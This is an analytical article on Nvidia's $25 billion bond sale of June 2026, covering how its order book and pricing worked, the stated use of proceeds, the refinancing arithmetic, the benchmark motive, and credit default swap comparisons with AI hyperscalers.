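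In the quarter to 26 April 2026, Nvidia got 54% of its revenue, or about $44 billion, from three direct customers. Direct customers buy from Nvidia itself and are often manufacturers that build servers for cloud companies.

Suppose that all three had stopped buying and that nobody had replaced them. If Nvidia had kept the same gross margin on its other sales and cut none of its operating expenses, its operating income for the quarter would have been, in millions of dollars:

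61,157 × 0.46 − 7,621 ≈ 20,511

That is still 51 times the combined quarterly interest of $404 million on the old and new debt. Under the same assumptions, operating income would cover the interest until revenue fell by about 87%, to $10.7 billion a quarter.

The calculation is too favorable to Nvidia in some respects. If Nvidia lost half its sales, it would probably have to cut prices, and it might not be able to sell all of the $25.8 billion of inventory it held in April. Customers also owed it $40.7 billion. If the three largest customers' share of that debt matched their share of revenue, about $22 billion would depend on their ability to pay. Nvidia could absorb losses of that size for a while, but its income would be falling at the same time.

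The 54% figure may also leave out the greater danger, a fall in demand from the cloud companies, which would be much harder to replace than a server manufacturer. If one manufacturer failed, the cloud companies could have another build their machines, and Nvidia would recover much of the business. Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* reported Nvidia's forecast that its five largest US hyperscaler customers would spend $1.3 trillion on AI the following year. If those companies decided together that they had built enough, orders from all the direct customers that supply them would fall at once.

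S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (August 2026) lists overcapacity and the durability of demand among the risks the agency was watching. S&P generally assumes in its models that from 2028 AI will bring in revenue faster and spending on data centers will grow more slowly. Spending would still be growing, and Nvidia could repay its debts from far lower sales than it has now. But the first of the June notes mature in 2028, after S&P's June forecasts for Nvidia end in January of that year.

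Nvidia looks able to repay the $11 billion due by 2031. Before the sale, it had more than four times that amount in cash and marketable bonds, so only a collapse in its business or very large payouts to shareholders would put repayment in doubt. The $6.5 billion due in 2046 and 2056 is riskier, because present earnings are a weak guide to a chip company's position twenty or thirty years later. Nvidia's S&P credit rating rose from one notch above junk in 2016 to AA in less than ten years. It could also fall a long way over the thirty-year life of the longest notes, whose holders do not share in the gains if Nvidia does even better than expected.

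A holder who takes that risk instead of buying a thirty-year Treasury receives about $6.50 more a year per $1,000. Holders benefit from the small size of the two longest tranches, which total $6.5 billion. Nvidia generated that much free cash flow in less than three weeks, on average, in the first half of fiscal 2027. It could easily set that sum aside, but the notes do not require it to.

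## How a reported $20 billion sale became $25 billion

On the morning of Monday, 15 June 2026, news outlets reported that Nvidia was selling about $20 billion of bonds, and early market talk put the spread on the thirty-year notes at roughly 90 basis points. By the end of the day, Nvidia had sold $25 billion, and the spread on those notes was 65 basis points. Borrowers normally have to pay more to borrow more, but the order book explains how Nvidia could raise a larger sum at a lower spread.

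### The day of the sale

Nvidia opened the sale by filing a preliminary prospectus, which describes notes to investors before the notes are priced. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's first bond sale since 2021 seeks $20bn+*, noted that the filing listed all seven tranches but left the dollar amounts and interest rates blank. Borrowers usually leave these blank until they know how much investors will buy and at what price.

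Reuters had published *Nvidia to raise US$20 billion in U.S. bond issuance* (2026) by 9:09 a.m. in New York, based on a term sheet that listed seven tranches and a source who gave the size. Orders then climbed to a peak of about $85 billion. Nvidia and the banks set the final terms later that day, and Nvidia filed them in a term sheet dated 15 June.

Investors paid for the notes and received them on 18 June, three business days later. Most trades in American bonds settle after one business day, so an investor who resold the notes immediately had to agree on a later delivery date with the buyer.

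### Whose number $20 billion was

The $20 billion figure came from unnamed sources. Reuters cited one source, and Bloomberg cited people with direct knowledge of the sale. Digital Today, relaying a CNBC report, wrote that Nvidia had not specified a size in its filing and that people familiar with the matter had put the target at about $20 billion. Any claim that Nvidia's filing announced a $20 billion sale is therefore wrong.

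The first amount Nvidia published was $25 billion. Reuters rewrote its story during the day, and by the sixth update it was attributing the $25 billion to Nvidia and still attributing the $20 billion to its source.

The three news organizations that reported the $20 billion figure may have spoken to some of the same people, so their reports may not be independent confirmations. Not all of them presented $20 billion as the target. Bloomberg reported that Nvidia was looking for at least $20 billion and might increase the sale, according to the opening of its story, carried in Telecomlive's *Nvidia kicks off first corporate bond offering in 5 years*. CNBC reported that the total could reach $25 billion, according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia Eyes $20B Debt Sale as AI Cash Flow Soars* (2026).

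So somebody close to the sale seems to have had the larger figure in mind before Nvidia set the final size. The $20 billion was probably closer to a minimum than to a plan that Nvidia changed because of overwhelming demand. Starting low carries little risk for a borrower, because raising the size suggests strong demand, while cutting it suggests weak demand. The software company Oracle similarly raised a sale from $15 billion to $18 billion in September 2025, according to Vontobel's *AI investment boom hits the bond market*.

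### How an order book sets the price

The fund manager de Quinsonas explains in *Is Initial Price Talk a genuine price discovery tool?* that banks usually publish a first indication of the price, called initial price talk, when they announce a sale. For investment-grade notes, they state it as a spread over Treasury yields, because those yields can move while the banks are still collecting orders. They generally make it more generous to investors than the final price they expect. Wang (2021) found in *Lifting the veil* that banks begin with a lower price, which means a wider spread, when they are less certain of demand.

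Investors then send in orders, each with an amount and sometimes a limit, such as "$100 million, but only at 70 basis points or more". If demand is strong, the banks announce a tighter spread and ask investors whether they still want the notes. Some reduce their orders or withdraw. In GlobalCapital's *Price Discovery*, a discussion among market participants, a banker at Crédit Agricole's investment bank acknowledged that tightening ruins some investors' trades and leaves many of them unhappy.

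The banks may repeat this once or twice before they recommend a final size and spread to the company. An invented order book shows how the two depend on each other:

| Lowest spread these investors accept (basis points) | Their orders ($ billion) | Total demand at that spread ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 65 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 75 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 90 | 4.0 | 12.0 |

At the initial guidance of 90 basis points, investors order $12 billion of notes. When the banks tighten the guidance to 65, investors withdraw $8 billion of those orders, leaving $4 billion. The company can sell all $4 billion at 65. Newspapers can then truthfully report that orders peaked at three times the size of the sale, even though the company could not have sold any more notes at that price.

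To sell $8 billion, it would have to offer 75 basis points, and it would have to offer them to everyone, including the investors who would have accepted 60. The yearly cost above the Treasury yield, in millions of dollars, would be:

4,000 × 0.0065 = 26

8,000 × 0.0075 = 60

The second $4 billion adds $34 million a year, or 85 basis points, although no buyer receives more than 75. Enlarging a sale costs the borrower more than the final spread on the added debt because it also raises the spread on the amount it could have borrowed more cheaply.

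A real sale by the operator of Heathrow Airport went through the same stages, according to ACT Wiki's *Pricing guidance*, a page run by a British association of corporate treasurers. The banks started at 165 to 170 basis points over a European benchmark rate and then lowered the spread to 150. Orders peaked at €2 billion, and Heathrow sold €650 million of notes at 148, also less than a third of the peak.

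In the last step, allocation, the banks divide the notes among the investors still in the book. They don't have to fill the same share of every order. A bank might prefer investors who are likely to hold the notes for years, or favor clients who bring it other business. *Conflicts of interest and associated conduct risks*, a report by IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, lists allocation among the areas where such conflicts were most evident, along with pricing and the quality of the information investors receive.

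### How firm the $85 billion was

Peak orders were several times the amount Nvidia sold:

85 / 25 = 3.4

That ratio overstates how many notes investors wanted. At 3.4 times, the average buyer receives about 29 cents of notes for every dollar ordered. A fund that wants $50 million of notes and expects to get that share has a reason to order $170 million. If every fund does the same, total orders more than triple even though no fund wants to own more notes.

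This padding is common enough that some borrowers have tried to stop it. GlobalCapital's *Tackling inflated orders is everyone's duty* describes how the French government's debt office, while selling a green bond, asked hedge funds and other short-term traders to order only what they wanted. That was a European government sale, made when the European Central Bank's support for the market was encouraging inflated orders, so it can't show how much padding was in Nvidia's order book.

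The $85 billion was also a peak, since Mealha wrote that orders reached "as high as" that sum. As the invented example shows, orders at the peak may disappear when the spread tightens. Firm demand at Nvidia's final spreads was probably well below $85 billion, though at least $25 billion if the banks placed all the notes.

A higher ratio of orders to bonds sold also doesn't mean that the borrower is safer. Oracle's 2025 sale drew nearly $88 billion of orders for $18 billion of notes, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle Raises $18 Billion in Second-Biggest Bond Sale This Year* (2025). Its ratio of 4.9 was well above Nvidia's, but Oracle was offering 137 basis points over Treasuries on its longest notes. Investors may order more bonds from a weaker company because it pays them more.

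Demand for Nvidia's notes came mainly from within the United States, one of the sources told Reuters. The source also said the sale surprised investors because Nvidia had said little in advance. They had only hours to decide, and those in Asia would have had to do so overnight, which may partly explain why foreign demand was smaller. Reuters did not break down demand by country or type of investor. Lauren Wagandt, a fund manager at T. Rowe Price, attributed the demand to Nvidia being a very high-quality company.

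The size of the order book is somewhat more impressive because the sale was a surprise and investors had little time to set money aside. The surprise may also have helped Nvidia. If traders had known for weeks that a large sale was coming, they could have demanded wider spreads on its older notes before the banks suggested a price for the new ones.

### What the tighter spread was worth

Dina described the 90 basis points on the thirty-year notes as early market talk rather than a final term. The spread fell by 25 basis points from there to 65. On $3.5 billion of notes, the difference is:

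3,500,000,000 × 0.0025 = 8,750,000

Nvidia pays $8.75 million less each year than it would have at the first spread, or $262.5 million less over thirty years. The spread on the ten-year notes fell by about as much, from about 75 basis points in the first discussions to about 50 at the end, according to 金融界's *英伟达五年来首次发债* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. That saves Nvidia another $10 million a year on $4 billion of notes.

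These savings are almost certainly not real, because Nvidia would not have paid the first spread anyway. In Oracle's sale, Vontobel estimated that the first guidance was 40 basis points above a fair spread on the five-year notes and 35 above on the ten-year notes. The banks then tightened the spreads by about 30 basis points, which still left them 5 to 10 above Vontobel's estimate.

Wang similarly finds that the average change between the first and final price of a corporate bond is large, and that it is smaller for companies with lower ratings. A company rated as highly as Nvidia could therefore expect a sizable improvement even on an ordinary day. IB Interview Questions' *Bond Order Book Mechanics and the Pricing Call*, a training guide for would-be bankers, gives 15 to 30 basis points as the usual range. If that range is roughly right, Nvidia's fall of 25 was good but not exceptional.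 Compared with a fall of 15, it saved Nvidia 10 basis points, or $3.5 million a year on the thirty-year notes.

The wide initial spread may also have inflated the orders. One participant in GlobalCapital's discussion wanted banks to start with tighter, more realistic spreads to reduce inflated orders. A wide first spread would have increased both the $85 billion and the 25 basis points, so they are not separate measures of enthusiasm for Nvidia.

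Nvidia's final borrowing cost was low partly because of the day it sold the bonds. Mealha reported that news of a framework deal between the United States and Iran had pushed investment-grade spreads to their narrowest since early February. But the calmer market probably explains little of the fall in Nvidia's spread during the sale, since the banks presumably took it into account when they set the first spread.

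### Why Nvidia stopped at $25 billion

Investors placed $85 billion of orders, so Nvidia could probably have borrowed more. Amazon had sold $37 billion of notes in a single deal earlier in 2026, so the American market could absorb a sale about 50% larger than Nvidia's. One of Reuters' sources said that Nvidia capped the sale at $25 billion to keep its spreads low and to set itself apart from the hyperscalers that were borrowing to pay for AI investments.

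The same logic applies as in the invented order book, but the sums are small for a company like Nvidia. Suppose it had matched Amazon's $37 billion, and the larger sale had widened every spread by 5 basis points. The first $25 billion would then have cost an extra $12.5 million a year, about 1% of the interest Nvidia agreed to pay. A company that needed the other $12 billion would have little reason to turn it down to save that much.

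If the source was right, Nvidia either had no pressing need for more cash or cared about the spread for reasons beyond the interest on these bonds. Wanting a benchmark, a motive Reuters also reported from a source, would be one such reason. Either explanation makes it less likely that Nvidia was trying to raise as much as it could.

The contrast between Nvidia and the hyperscalers is clearer in total borrowing than in the size of the sale. Meta and Oracle had each issued $25 billion of bonds in 2026, by Mealha's count, the same amount Nvidia sold in one day. But Alphabet raised more than $85 billion of debt in the first quarter of 2026 and owed over $100 billion by the end of that quarter, about three times the face value of all Nvidia's notes after the June sale.

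The explanation also comes from one unnamed person, and people involved in a sale have a reason to make the borrower look disciplined. Nvidia did borrow $5 billion more than the morning's reports said. But the cap fits CNBC's report that the sale might reach $25 billion. If Nvidia had set that limit in advance, strong orders would have let it borrow the full amount, and the banks could then have used any remaining demand to tighten the spreads.

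## The stated purpose: repaying old notes and general corporate purposes

In the prospectus for the June sale, Nvidia said it would use the $25 billion to repay existing notes and for general corporate purposes. In the debt note of its report for the quarter ended 26 July, Nvidia (2026) wrote only that it had issued the notes "for general corporate purposes". The two descriptions don't conflict, because repaying debt is itself a general corporate purpose. But it would be odd to leave out repayment if replacing old debt with new had been the main reason for the sale.

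### What "general corporate purposes" permits

"General corporate purposes" covers almost anything a company can lawfully spend money on. Nvidia could pay suppliers or taxes, buy other companies or stakes in them, repurchase its own shares, or pay dividends. It could also hold the money in Treasuries for years.

Under US securities rules, a company must tell buyers the main purposes of the money it is raising and roughly how much will go to each. A company without a specific plan may say so instead and explain why it is raising the money. Large companies that borrow regularly tend to cite "general corporate purposes", which lets them decide later how to spend the money and avoids revealing their plans to competitors and suppliers. Nvidia is still barred from misleading buyers about its intentions, but it would be very hard to prove that it had done so with a description this broad.

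Some bonds commit the borrower to a particular use of the money. A company that borrows to pay for a specific takeover often promises to buy the notes back, typically at 101% of face value, if the takeover falls through. The issuer of a green bond usually promises to spend the money on environmental projects and to report each year how much it has spent. Nvidia made no comparable promise to its noteholders, so they couldn't object if it used none of the proceeds to repay old notes.

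Some press accounts were more definite about the purpose than the prospectus was. A few described the sale as mainly a refinancing, though that is only one of the uses the prospectus permits. Others wrote that Nvidia was borrowing to build data centers, which the prospectus also allows but Nvidia did not give as the purpose.

Data center construction is also a poor fit with the accounts. Nvidia spent $4.4 billion on property, equipment and intangible assets of every kind in the first half of fiscal 2027, about $2.7 billion of it in the second quarter. At the second quarter's pace, $25 billion would last more than two years. Even after that spending, Nvidia had $21.3 billion of free cash flow in the second quarter. The explanation suits the hyperscalers better, since they build most of the data centers that use Nvidia's chips and have borrowed heavily to do so. (Nvidia does support its customers'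 data centers through investments and guarantees, which is a different use of money from building its own.)

### How much of the sale refinancing could explain

Nvidia had only $8.5 billion of notes to refinance. In billions of dollars:

25.0 − 8.5 = 16.5

Repaying every old note the day after the sale would have left about two-thirds of the new money for other uses. The share left for other uses is almost certainly much larger, because few of the old notes were close to maturity. Only the $1 billion of 3.20% notes from 2016 were due within a year, in September 2026. That is 4% of the sale, and at its second-quarter rate Nvidia generated $1 billion of free cash flow in a little over four days.

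Upcoming repayments explain little of Nvidia's borrowing, even if it was borrowing years ahead, as companies sometimes do to avoid having to borrow at a bad time. Its old notes required $2.25 billion of repayments by the end of June 2028 and a total of $5 billion by the end of June 2031. A fifth of what Nvidia borrowed would therefore have covered five years of repayments. The other $3.5 billion was not due until 2040 or later.

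The maturities Nvidia chose also look wrong for a refinancing. A company worried about repaying its old notes would normally sell new ones that fall due at other times. Nvidia instead added to two repayments it already owed. It had $1.25 billion due in June 2028 and another $1.25 billion due in June 2031, and it sold $3.5 billion of new notes due in the first month and $4 billion due in the second.

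Nvidia had no commercial paper outstanding in April or July, so it had none to refinance. Companies often sell bonds to pay off this kind of short-term debt.

### Why early repayment would have been expensive

Companies usually repay notes early when they can borrow again more cheaply. In June Nvidia would have had to pay more on every one of its old notes. The clearest case is the $1.25 billion of 1.55% notes due in June 2028, because Nvidia sold new notes with a 4.25% coupon that mature in the same month. In millions of dollars a year, replacing one with the other would cost an extra:

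1,250 × (0.0425 − 0.0155) = 33.75

Over the two years to maturity, that comes to $67.5 million, and Nvidia would gain nothing because it would still owe the same amount on the same date.

The same comparison works for the other old notes if each is matched with the new tranche closest in maturity. The comparison excludes the September 2026 notes because Nvidia had to repay them within three months anyway.

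| Old notes | Nearest new notes | Face value ($ million) | Rise in coupon (percentage points) | Extra interest ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55% due 2028 | 4.25% due 2028 | 1,250 | 2.700 | 33.75 |
| 2.85% due 2030 | 4.35% due 2029 | 1,500 | 1.500 | 22.50 |
| 2.00% due 2031 | 4.50% due 2031 | 1,250 | 2.500 | 31.25 |
| 3.50% due 2040 | 4.95% due 2036 | 1,000 | 1.450 | 14.50 |
| 3.50% due 2050 | 5.55% due 2046 | 2,000 | 2.050 | 41.00 |
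| 3.70% due 2060 | 5.625% due 2056 | 500 | 1.925 | 9.63 |
| Total | | 7,500 | | 152.63 |

Replacing all six would have raised the yearly interest on that $7.5 billion by 72%, from about $211 million to $363 million. Nvidia could easily have afforded the increase, but it would have given up cheap debt for no obvious benefit.

The other obstacle is the redemption price. Treasury yields were above 4% and the old notes all had coupons of 3.70% or less, so their remaining payments were worth less than face value. Under the make-whole terms, Nvidia would therefore have had to pay face value. Redeeming all the old notes would have cost $8.5 billion, $1.1 billion more than their April market value of $7.4 billion.

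The $2 billion of 3.50% notes due in 2050 would have accounted for about half of that loss. At a yield of 5.6%, roughly what Nvidia paid on its new long-term notes, each $1,000 of the 2050 notes is worth about $725. By redeeming them all at face value, Nvidia would have paid holders around $550 million more than the notes were worth.

Nvidia could have avoided the redemption price by buying notes from willing sellers at the market price, but it would have saved nothing if it had borrowed the money to do so. At the 4.273% yield on the new two-year notes, the old 1.55% notes were worth about $948 per $1,000 of face value, or $1,185 million in total. If Nvidia had bought them all at that price with money from the new 4.25% notes, it would have owed about $64 million less in June 2028. Until then, it would have paid about $31 million more interest each year, and those payments, with interest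 on them at 4.273%, also add up to about $64 million.

So Nvidia would have broken even at best. Accounting rules would have let it book a gain of roughly $65 million on the day of the purchase, but higher interest in later years would have offset that gain. Holders asked to sell a whole issue usually want more than the market price, so the exchange would probably have produced a small loss.

### What Nvidia repaid and what it still owed

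All seven sets of old notes were still outstanding at their full face value on 26 July, more than five weeks after Nvidia received the money. Its cash flow statement for the first half of the year shows $24,896 million of proceeds from issuing debt and no repayment of notes.

| $ million | 25 January 2026 | 26 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Face value of all notes | 8,500 | 33,500 |
| Discounts and issuance costs not yet charged as interest | −32 | −134 |
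| Debt on the balance sheet | 8,468 | 33,366 |
| Of which due within a year | 999 | 1,000 |
| Of which long-term debt | 7,469 | 32,366 |

The often-quoted $32.4 billion covers only long-term debt and leaves out the $1 billion due in September. Long-term debt rose by $24.9 billion over the six months, almost exactly what Nvidia received from the sale. If Nvidia had used a meaningful part of the money to retire old notes, the increase would have been smaller.

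The $24,896 million is about $21 million less than the banks paid Nvidia for the notes. The difference probably went on legal, accounting, rating agency and filing fees.

The closest thing to a debt repayment in those accounts was a $2.9 billion payment to Groq, a chip company whose technology Nvidia had licensed. Nvidia still owed part of the license price in January and paid most or all of the $2.9 billion after April. The payment was unrelated to the old notes.

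By late July, redeeming its notes at face value would have been an even worse deal for Nvidia than in June, because their market value had fallen. Nvidia estimated that its notes, old and new, were worth $31.4 billion on 26 July, or $2.1 billion below face value. The April value of the old notes plus the price investors paid for the new ones comes to about $32.4 billion, so holders had lost roughly $1 billion.

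Interest expense also fits a company that added debt without retiring any. It rose from $102 million in the quarter before the sale to $227 million in the quarter that included it, compared with $62 million a year earlier. The new notes were outstanding for only 38 days of that quarter. Their effective interest rates, which include the price discounts and selling costs, average 4.92%, or about $1,229 million a year. In millions of dollars, using the 360-day year that is standard for American company bonds:

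1,229 × 38 / 360 ≈ 130

The actual increase was $125 million. The new notes therefore account for all of it, and a small fall in Nvidia's other interest costs explains the difference. The payment to Groq is one likely reason for that fall, because Nvidia had been recording interest on money it owed for acquisitions and similar deals.

The $227 million is less than what the debt costs in a normal quarter. With the new notes outstanding for all three months, total interest expense should have been roughly $400 million in the quarter to 25 October.

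The $1 billion of September notes came due during that quarter. Nvidia almost certainly repaid them, since Moody's kept its rating at Aa1 in November and would have cut it after a missed payment. Assuming no other note sales or redemptions, the repayment left $32.5 billion of notes outstanding and cut Nvidia's annual interest by about $33 million. Nvidia also paid shareholders $28.1 billion through buybacks and dividends that quarter.

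### Why nobody can trace the bond money

Nvidia could repay the September notes with the proceeds of the June bonds and put cash from customers into Treasuries, or it could put the bond proceeds into Treasuries and repay the notes with the cash from customers. Only the first sounds like a refinancing, but both leave Nvidia with the same assets and debts, so the distinction has no economic meaning.

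The same problem applies to the whole sale. Nvidia began the second quarter with $50.3 billion of cash and marketable debt securities, then received $24.9 billion from the notes and $21.3 billion of free cash flow. It ended the quarter with $56.6 billion, so about $40 billion went to other uses, net of what it received from selling shares. The accounts are consistent with the bond money having gone to buybacks, to investments in other companies, or partly to the cash that remained.

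If Nvidia had made the same payments without selling the bonds, its cash and marketable debt securities would have fallen to about $31.7 billion by 26 July, instead of rising by more than $6 billion. That would still have been enough to repay the September notes 31 times over.

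## Setting a market price for Nvidia's credit

Repaying old debt accounts for little of the $25 billion. Reuters reported on the day of the sale that, according to one source, Nvidia mainly wanted to establish a liquid benchmark for its cost of credit, more than to fund capital spending. Such a benchmark is a set of notes that trade often enough for anyone to see what the market charges Nvidia to borrow.

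The benchmark explanation comes from an unnamed source, and Nvidia's spokesperson mentioned only general corporate purposes and refinancing. The Miami Herald (2026) repeats the explanation but credits it to Bloomberg. That attribution may be a mistake, or Bloomberg may also have confirmed the explanation, perhaps through the same source.

Robert Schiffman of Bloomberg Intelligence offered a different explanation in a Bloomberg story that circulated as *Nvidia joins AI borrowing frenzy with $25 million bond sale* (2026; the title should say "billion"). He thought relatively cheap long-term debt could lower Nvidia's average cost of capital and help it fund partnerships with companies such as OpenAI without weakening its credit. This was an outside analyst's opinion, and it is compatible with the benchmark explanation.

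### How a benchmark works

Suppose Nvidia wanted to sell eight-year notes shortly after the June sale. Investors would look at the notes on either side. The seven-year notes had a spread of 45 basis points and the ten-year notes 50, and eight years is a third of the way from seven to ten:

45 + (50 − 45) / 3 ≈ 47

The banks would start from about 47 basis points, adjust for how the notes had traded since, and add a little to attract buyers. If a company has enough notes, banks can do this for any maturity. A company's yield curve is the line through the yields of its notes, from the shortest maturity to the longest.

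The method depends on recent prices. If a note last traded two weeks ago, investors have to guess how much the market has changed since then. They ask for extra yield to cover that uncertainty, on top of the extra yield they want for notes that are hard to sell. Both problems are usually smaller for large issues, because more investors own the notes and dealers can find a buyer or seller more easily.

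### Why the old notes were a poor guide

Nvidia already had seven sets of notes in June, but they were small and their maturities were unevenly spaced. The table compares them with the maturities Nvidia chose for the new notes.

| Maturity | Closest old note | Distance from that maturity | Old note ($ billion) | New note ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | June 2028 | None | 1.25 | 3.5 |
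| 3 years | April 2030 | 10 months | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 years | June 2031 | None | 1.25 | 4.0 |
| 7 years | June 2031 | 2 years | 1.25 | 3.5 |
| 10 years | April 2040 | Almost 4 years | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 20 years | April 2050 | Almost 4 years | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 30 years | April 2060 | Almost 4 years | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Before the sale, Nvidia had no bonds maturing between 2031 and 2040, so anyone pricing a ten-year note would have had to interpolate between those two dates. The new notes leave no gap between maturities longer than about six years, and the average new issue is almost three times the size of the average old one.

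The long notes from 2020 also seem to have traded very little. TradingView's *NVD bonds*, a listing from around November 2024, shows volumes of 504,000 for the 2040 notes, 131,000 for the 2050 notes and 63,000 for the 2060 notes. If those are dollars of face value, less than 0.01% of the $2 billion of 2050 notes traded. One snapshot from one data site can't establish a normal day's trading, but it is consistent with Nvidia having no liquid long-term debt.

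The 2050 notes pay only 3.5%, so they stood at 76.7% of face value in the same listing. A note that far below face value gives its holder less interest each year and a large gain at maturity, which some investors like and others avoid. Its yield is therefore an imperfect guide to what investors would want on a new note priced near its $1,000 face value.

The number of banks may have mattered too. According to Davis Polk's *NVIDIA $5 billion notes offering*, one underwriter handled the 2020 sale, whereas three banks ran the 2026 sale. Banks that underwrite notes often go on to trade them, so the new notes probably started with more dealers willing to quote a price.

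### How well the benchmark explains the sale

The maturities Nvidia chose are the best evidence for the benchmark explanation. It sold notes at two, three, five, seven, ten, twenty and thirty years, exactly the maturities at which the US Treasury regularly sells ordinary fixed-rate notes and bonds, so each Nvidia note can be compared with a Treasury of the same maturity. This also helps explain why Nvidia added debt due in June 2028 and June 2031, when it already had notes to repay, which looked odd for a refinancing. Nvidia's 2020 sale covered only maturities of ten years or more, and its 2021 sale only those of ten years or less.

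Nvidia also made the seven tranches nearly equal in size. A company matching its debts to planned spending would be more likely to need a large sum in some years and little in others. Still, these maturities are standard for very large bond sales, and spreading $25 billion evenly across them is a sensible way to find buyers, whatever the money is for.

The reported decision to stop at $25 billion also fits this motive, since a company that wants a favorable reference price has a reason to keep its spread low. But the market reprices the notes every day, and later lenders don't have to accept the June spread.

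The $25 billion total is harder to explain. Nvidia could have created a usable yield curve with $9 billion, by selling $3 billion each of five-, ten- and thirty-year notes. Seven issues of $2 billion each, the size of its largest old note, would have totaled $14 billion. Larger issues trade more easily, so Nvidia may have borrowed some of the remaining $11 billion to $16 billion to make the bonds more liquid, but that seems unlikely to explain all of it.

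The savings from a benchmark also look small. Vontobel estimated that the final spreads in Oracle's 2025 bond sale were 5 to 10 basis points above a fair level. If a liquid curve let Nvidia avoid 5 basis points of extra spread on another $25 billion, it would save $12.5 million a year, about 1% of the interest on the June notes. Nvidia might not save even that much, because Oracle paid the extra spread despite already having a large stock of traded bonds.

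A benchmark would be more useful to a company that expected to use its credit much more, for example through guarantees. In August, Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for an OpenAI affiliate's data center space in Ohio. Each lease runs for twenty years. The project's backers are relying partly on Nvidia's credit, and since June they have been able to look up what investors charge to lend to Nvidia for twenty years. However, nobody has reported that Nvidia had this use in mind when it sold the notes.

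Nvidia does not appear to have used the curve for another bond sale so far. It sold no more notes between the June sale and 26 July, when it had no commercial paper outstanding. *两大信用评级机构最新发声！英伟达标普信用评级或90天内下调* (郑, 2026), a review of Nvidia's credit standing in late November, mentions no later sale. This counts only slightly against the benchmark explanation, because Nvidia waited almost fifteen months between its 2020 and 2021 sales, and selling debt became much harder for AI companies soon after June.

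### Nvidia's debt beside the hyperscalers'

Nvidia's sale was a small part of a borrowing wave. Mark (2026), in *Nvidia got its bounce. Credit markets aren't buying the whole story*, put investment-grade borrowing by five major hyperscalers at $218 billion by early October 2026, more than twice the total for 2025. Nvidia's $25 billion equals about 11% of the 2026 figure.

Axios' *AI debt boom ramps up with Nvidia bond sale* (2026) treated the sale as part of the same trend, in which even the most cash-rich companies need investors' money to pay for AI. That describes the hyperscalers better than Nvidia. Mark expected the five hyperscalers to spend nearly $700 billion on AI in 2026. According to 龙, in *英伟达CDS创纪录飙升，甲骨文遭降级*, Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter for the first time in its more than twenty years as a listed company. Nvidia still generated $21.3 billion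 of free cash flow in its quarter to 26 July.

The companies sold bonds at different times and with different maturities, so the spreads on those sales are difficult to compare. The fees on credit default swaps can be compared on the same day and at the same maturity, because most trading is in five-year contracts. A swap works like insurance. The buyer pays a yearly fee, and the seller makes up the loss if the company defaults. At 82 basis points, protecting $10 million of debt costs $82,000 a year.

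The table's prices for 27 July 2026 come from 龙 for Alphabet and from 财联社's *英伟达五年期CDS创纪录狂飙，AI循环融资担忧彻底引爆？* (2026) for the rest. The ratings of Alphabet, Amazon and Meta come from Janus Henderson's *Mega issuance and the AI arms race*, which put every hyperscaler except Oracle at AA- or higher.

| Company | Recent borrowing | Credit rating | Five-year swap (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | More than $85 billion of debt, first quarter of 2026 | AA- or higher | 67 |
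| Nvidia | $25 billion, June 2026 | AA | 82 |
| Oracle | $18 billion, September 2025 | BBB- | 215 |
| Amazon | $37 billion in one sale, early 2026 | AA- or higher | Record high |
| Meta | Filed for up to $30 billion, October 2025 | AA- or higher | Record high |

Oracle is the clear outlier. Its swaps had started the year at 144 basis points, and S&P cut its rating to BBB-, one notch above junk, after the company announced $70 billion of data center investment for the coming year. More surprisingly, protection against Nvidia's default cost more than protection against Alphabet's, although Nvidia had far less debt and Alphabet was spending more cash than it brought in.

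Nvidia's credit default swaps rose by as much as 14 basis points that Monday, to a record. The immediate cause was reports that Nvidia was discussing more than $750 billion of AI infrastructure deals, including guarantees for OpenAI. Critics call such arrangements circular because Nvidia supports companies that then buy or use its chips. Jensen Huang called that criticism "ridiculous" (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia's $750bn AI deals push its credit default swaps to record*).

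The worry lasted more than a day. *Nvidia is the lender because banks will not do it alone* (Mark, 2026) reports that the swaps closed near 83 basis points on 28 August. Axios' *Investors sour on Big Tech debt amid AI arms race* (2025) had reported five-year swaps at 80 basis points in its account of Oracle's troubles, which Bank of America's analysts took as a warning.

These fees probably overstate investors' fear of an Nvidia default. Some buyers may be using the swaps to hedge against a general fall in AI investments, which would raise the price whatever they thought of Nvidia's finances. Assuming the same 40% recovery as for the June notes, a fee of 82 basis points implies about a 7% chance of default over five years, which is high for a company that holds more in cash and bonds than it owes.

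The swaps also slightly weaken the benchmark explanation. They had been trading actively since November 2025, so investors could already see a market price for Nvidia's credit seven months before the sale. But that price was mainly for five-year credit, and the notes added maturities up to thirty years. Nvidia may also have hoped that a modest sale at narrow spreads would set it apart from the hyperscalers, but within six weeks little of that distinction remained in swap prices.

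### Nvidia's exposure to its customers' borrowing

Nvidia depends on the borrowing wave mostly as a supplier of chips to many of the borrowers. Hyperscalers accounted for $48.7 billion, or 51%, of its revenue in the quarter to 26 July. Another 42% came from a group that includes AI clouds (smaller companies that rent out computing power) and industrial and other business customers. If lenders became unwilling to finance these customers, Nvidia could lose sales and face a wider spread on its own notes at the same time.

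Some of Nvidia's customers already faced high borrowing costs. *Nvidia's Huang says CoreWeave needs no backstop* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that credit default swaps on CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, implied a 60% chance of default in mid-October. On the same day, Huang said that CoreWeave's cost of capital was falling. Strong companies could also face high borrowing costs. In July, a fund manager quoted by 财联社 compared the price of $12 billion of financing for a Meta data center in Texas with that of debt rated B-, well below investment grade.

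Because of this connection, investors who own Nvidia's notes alongside Amazon's or Meta's are less diversified than they seem. Nvidia itself is better protected, because it borrowed at fixed rates before the market worsened, and the first of the June notes isn't due until 2028. It would have benefited from this even if it hadn't cared about a benchmark, and the benefit gives some support to the idea that Nvidia wanted to raise money while that was easy.

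### How the notes have traded since June

Nvidia's accounts contain the clearest evidence for the first few weeks. By 26 July, holders of its old and new notes had lost roughly $1 billion, about 3% of what the notes had been worth. A rise of one percentage point in yields cuts the notes' combined value by a little under 7%, so yields had probably risen by 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points on average.

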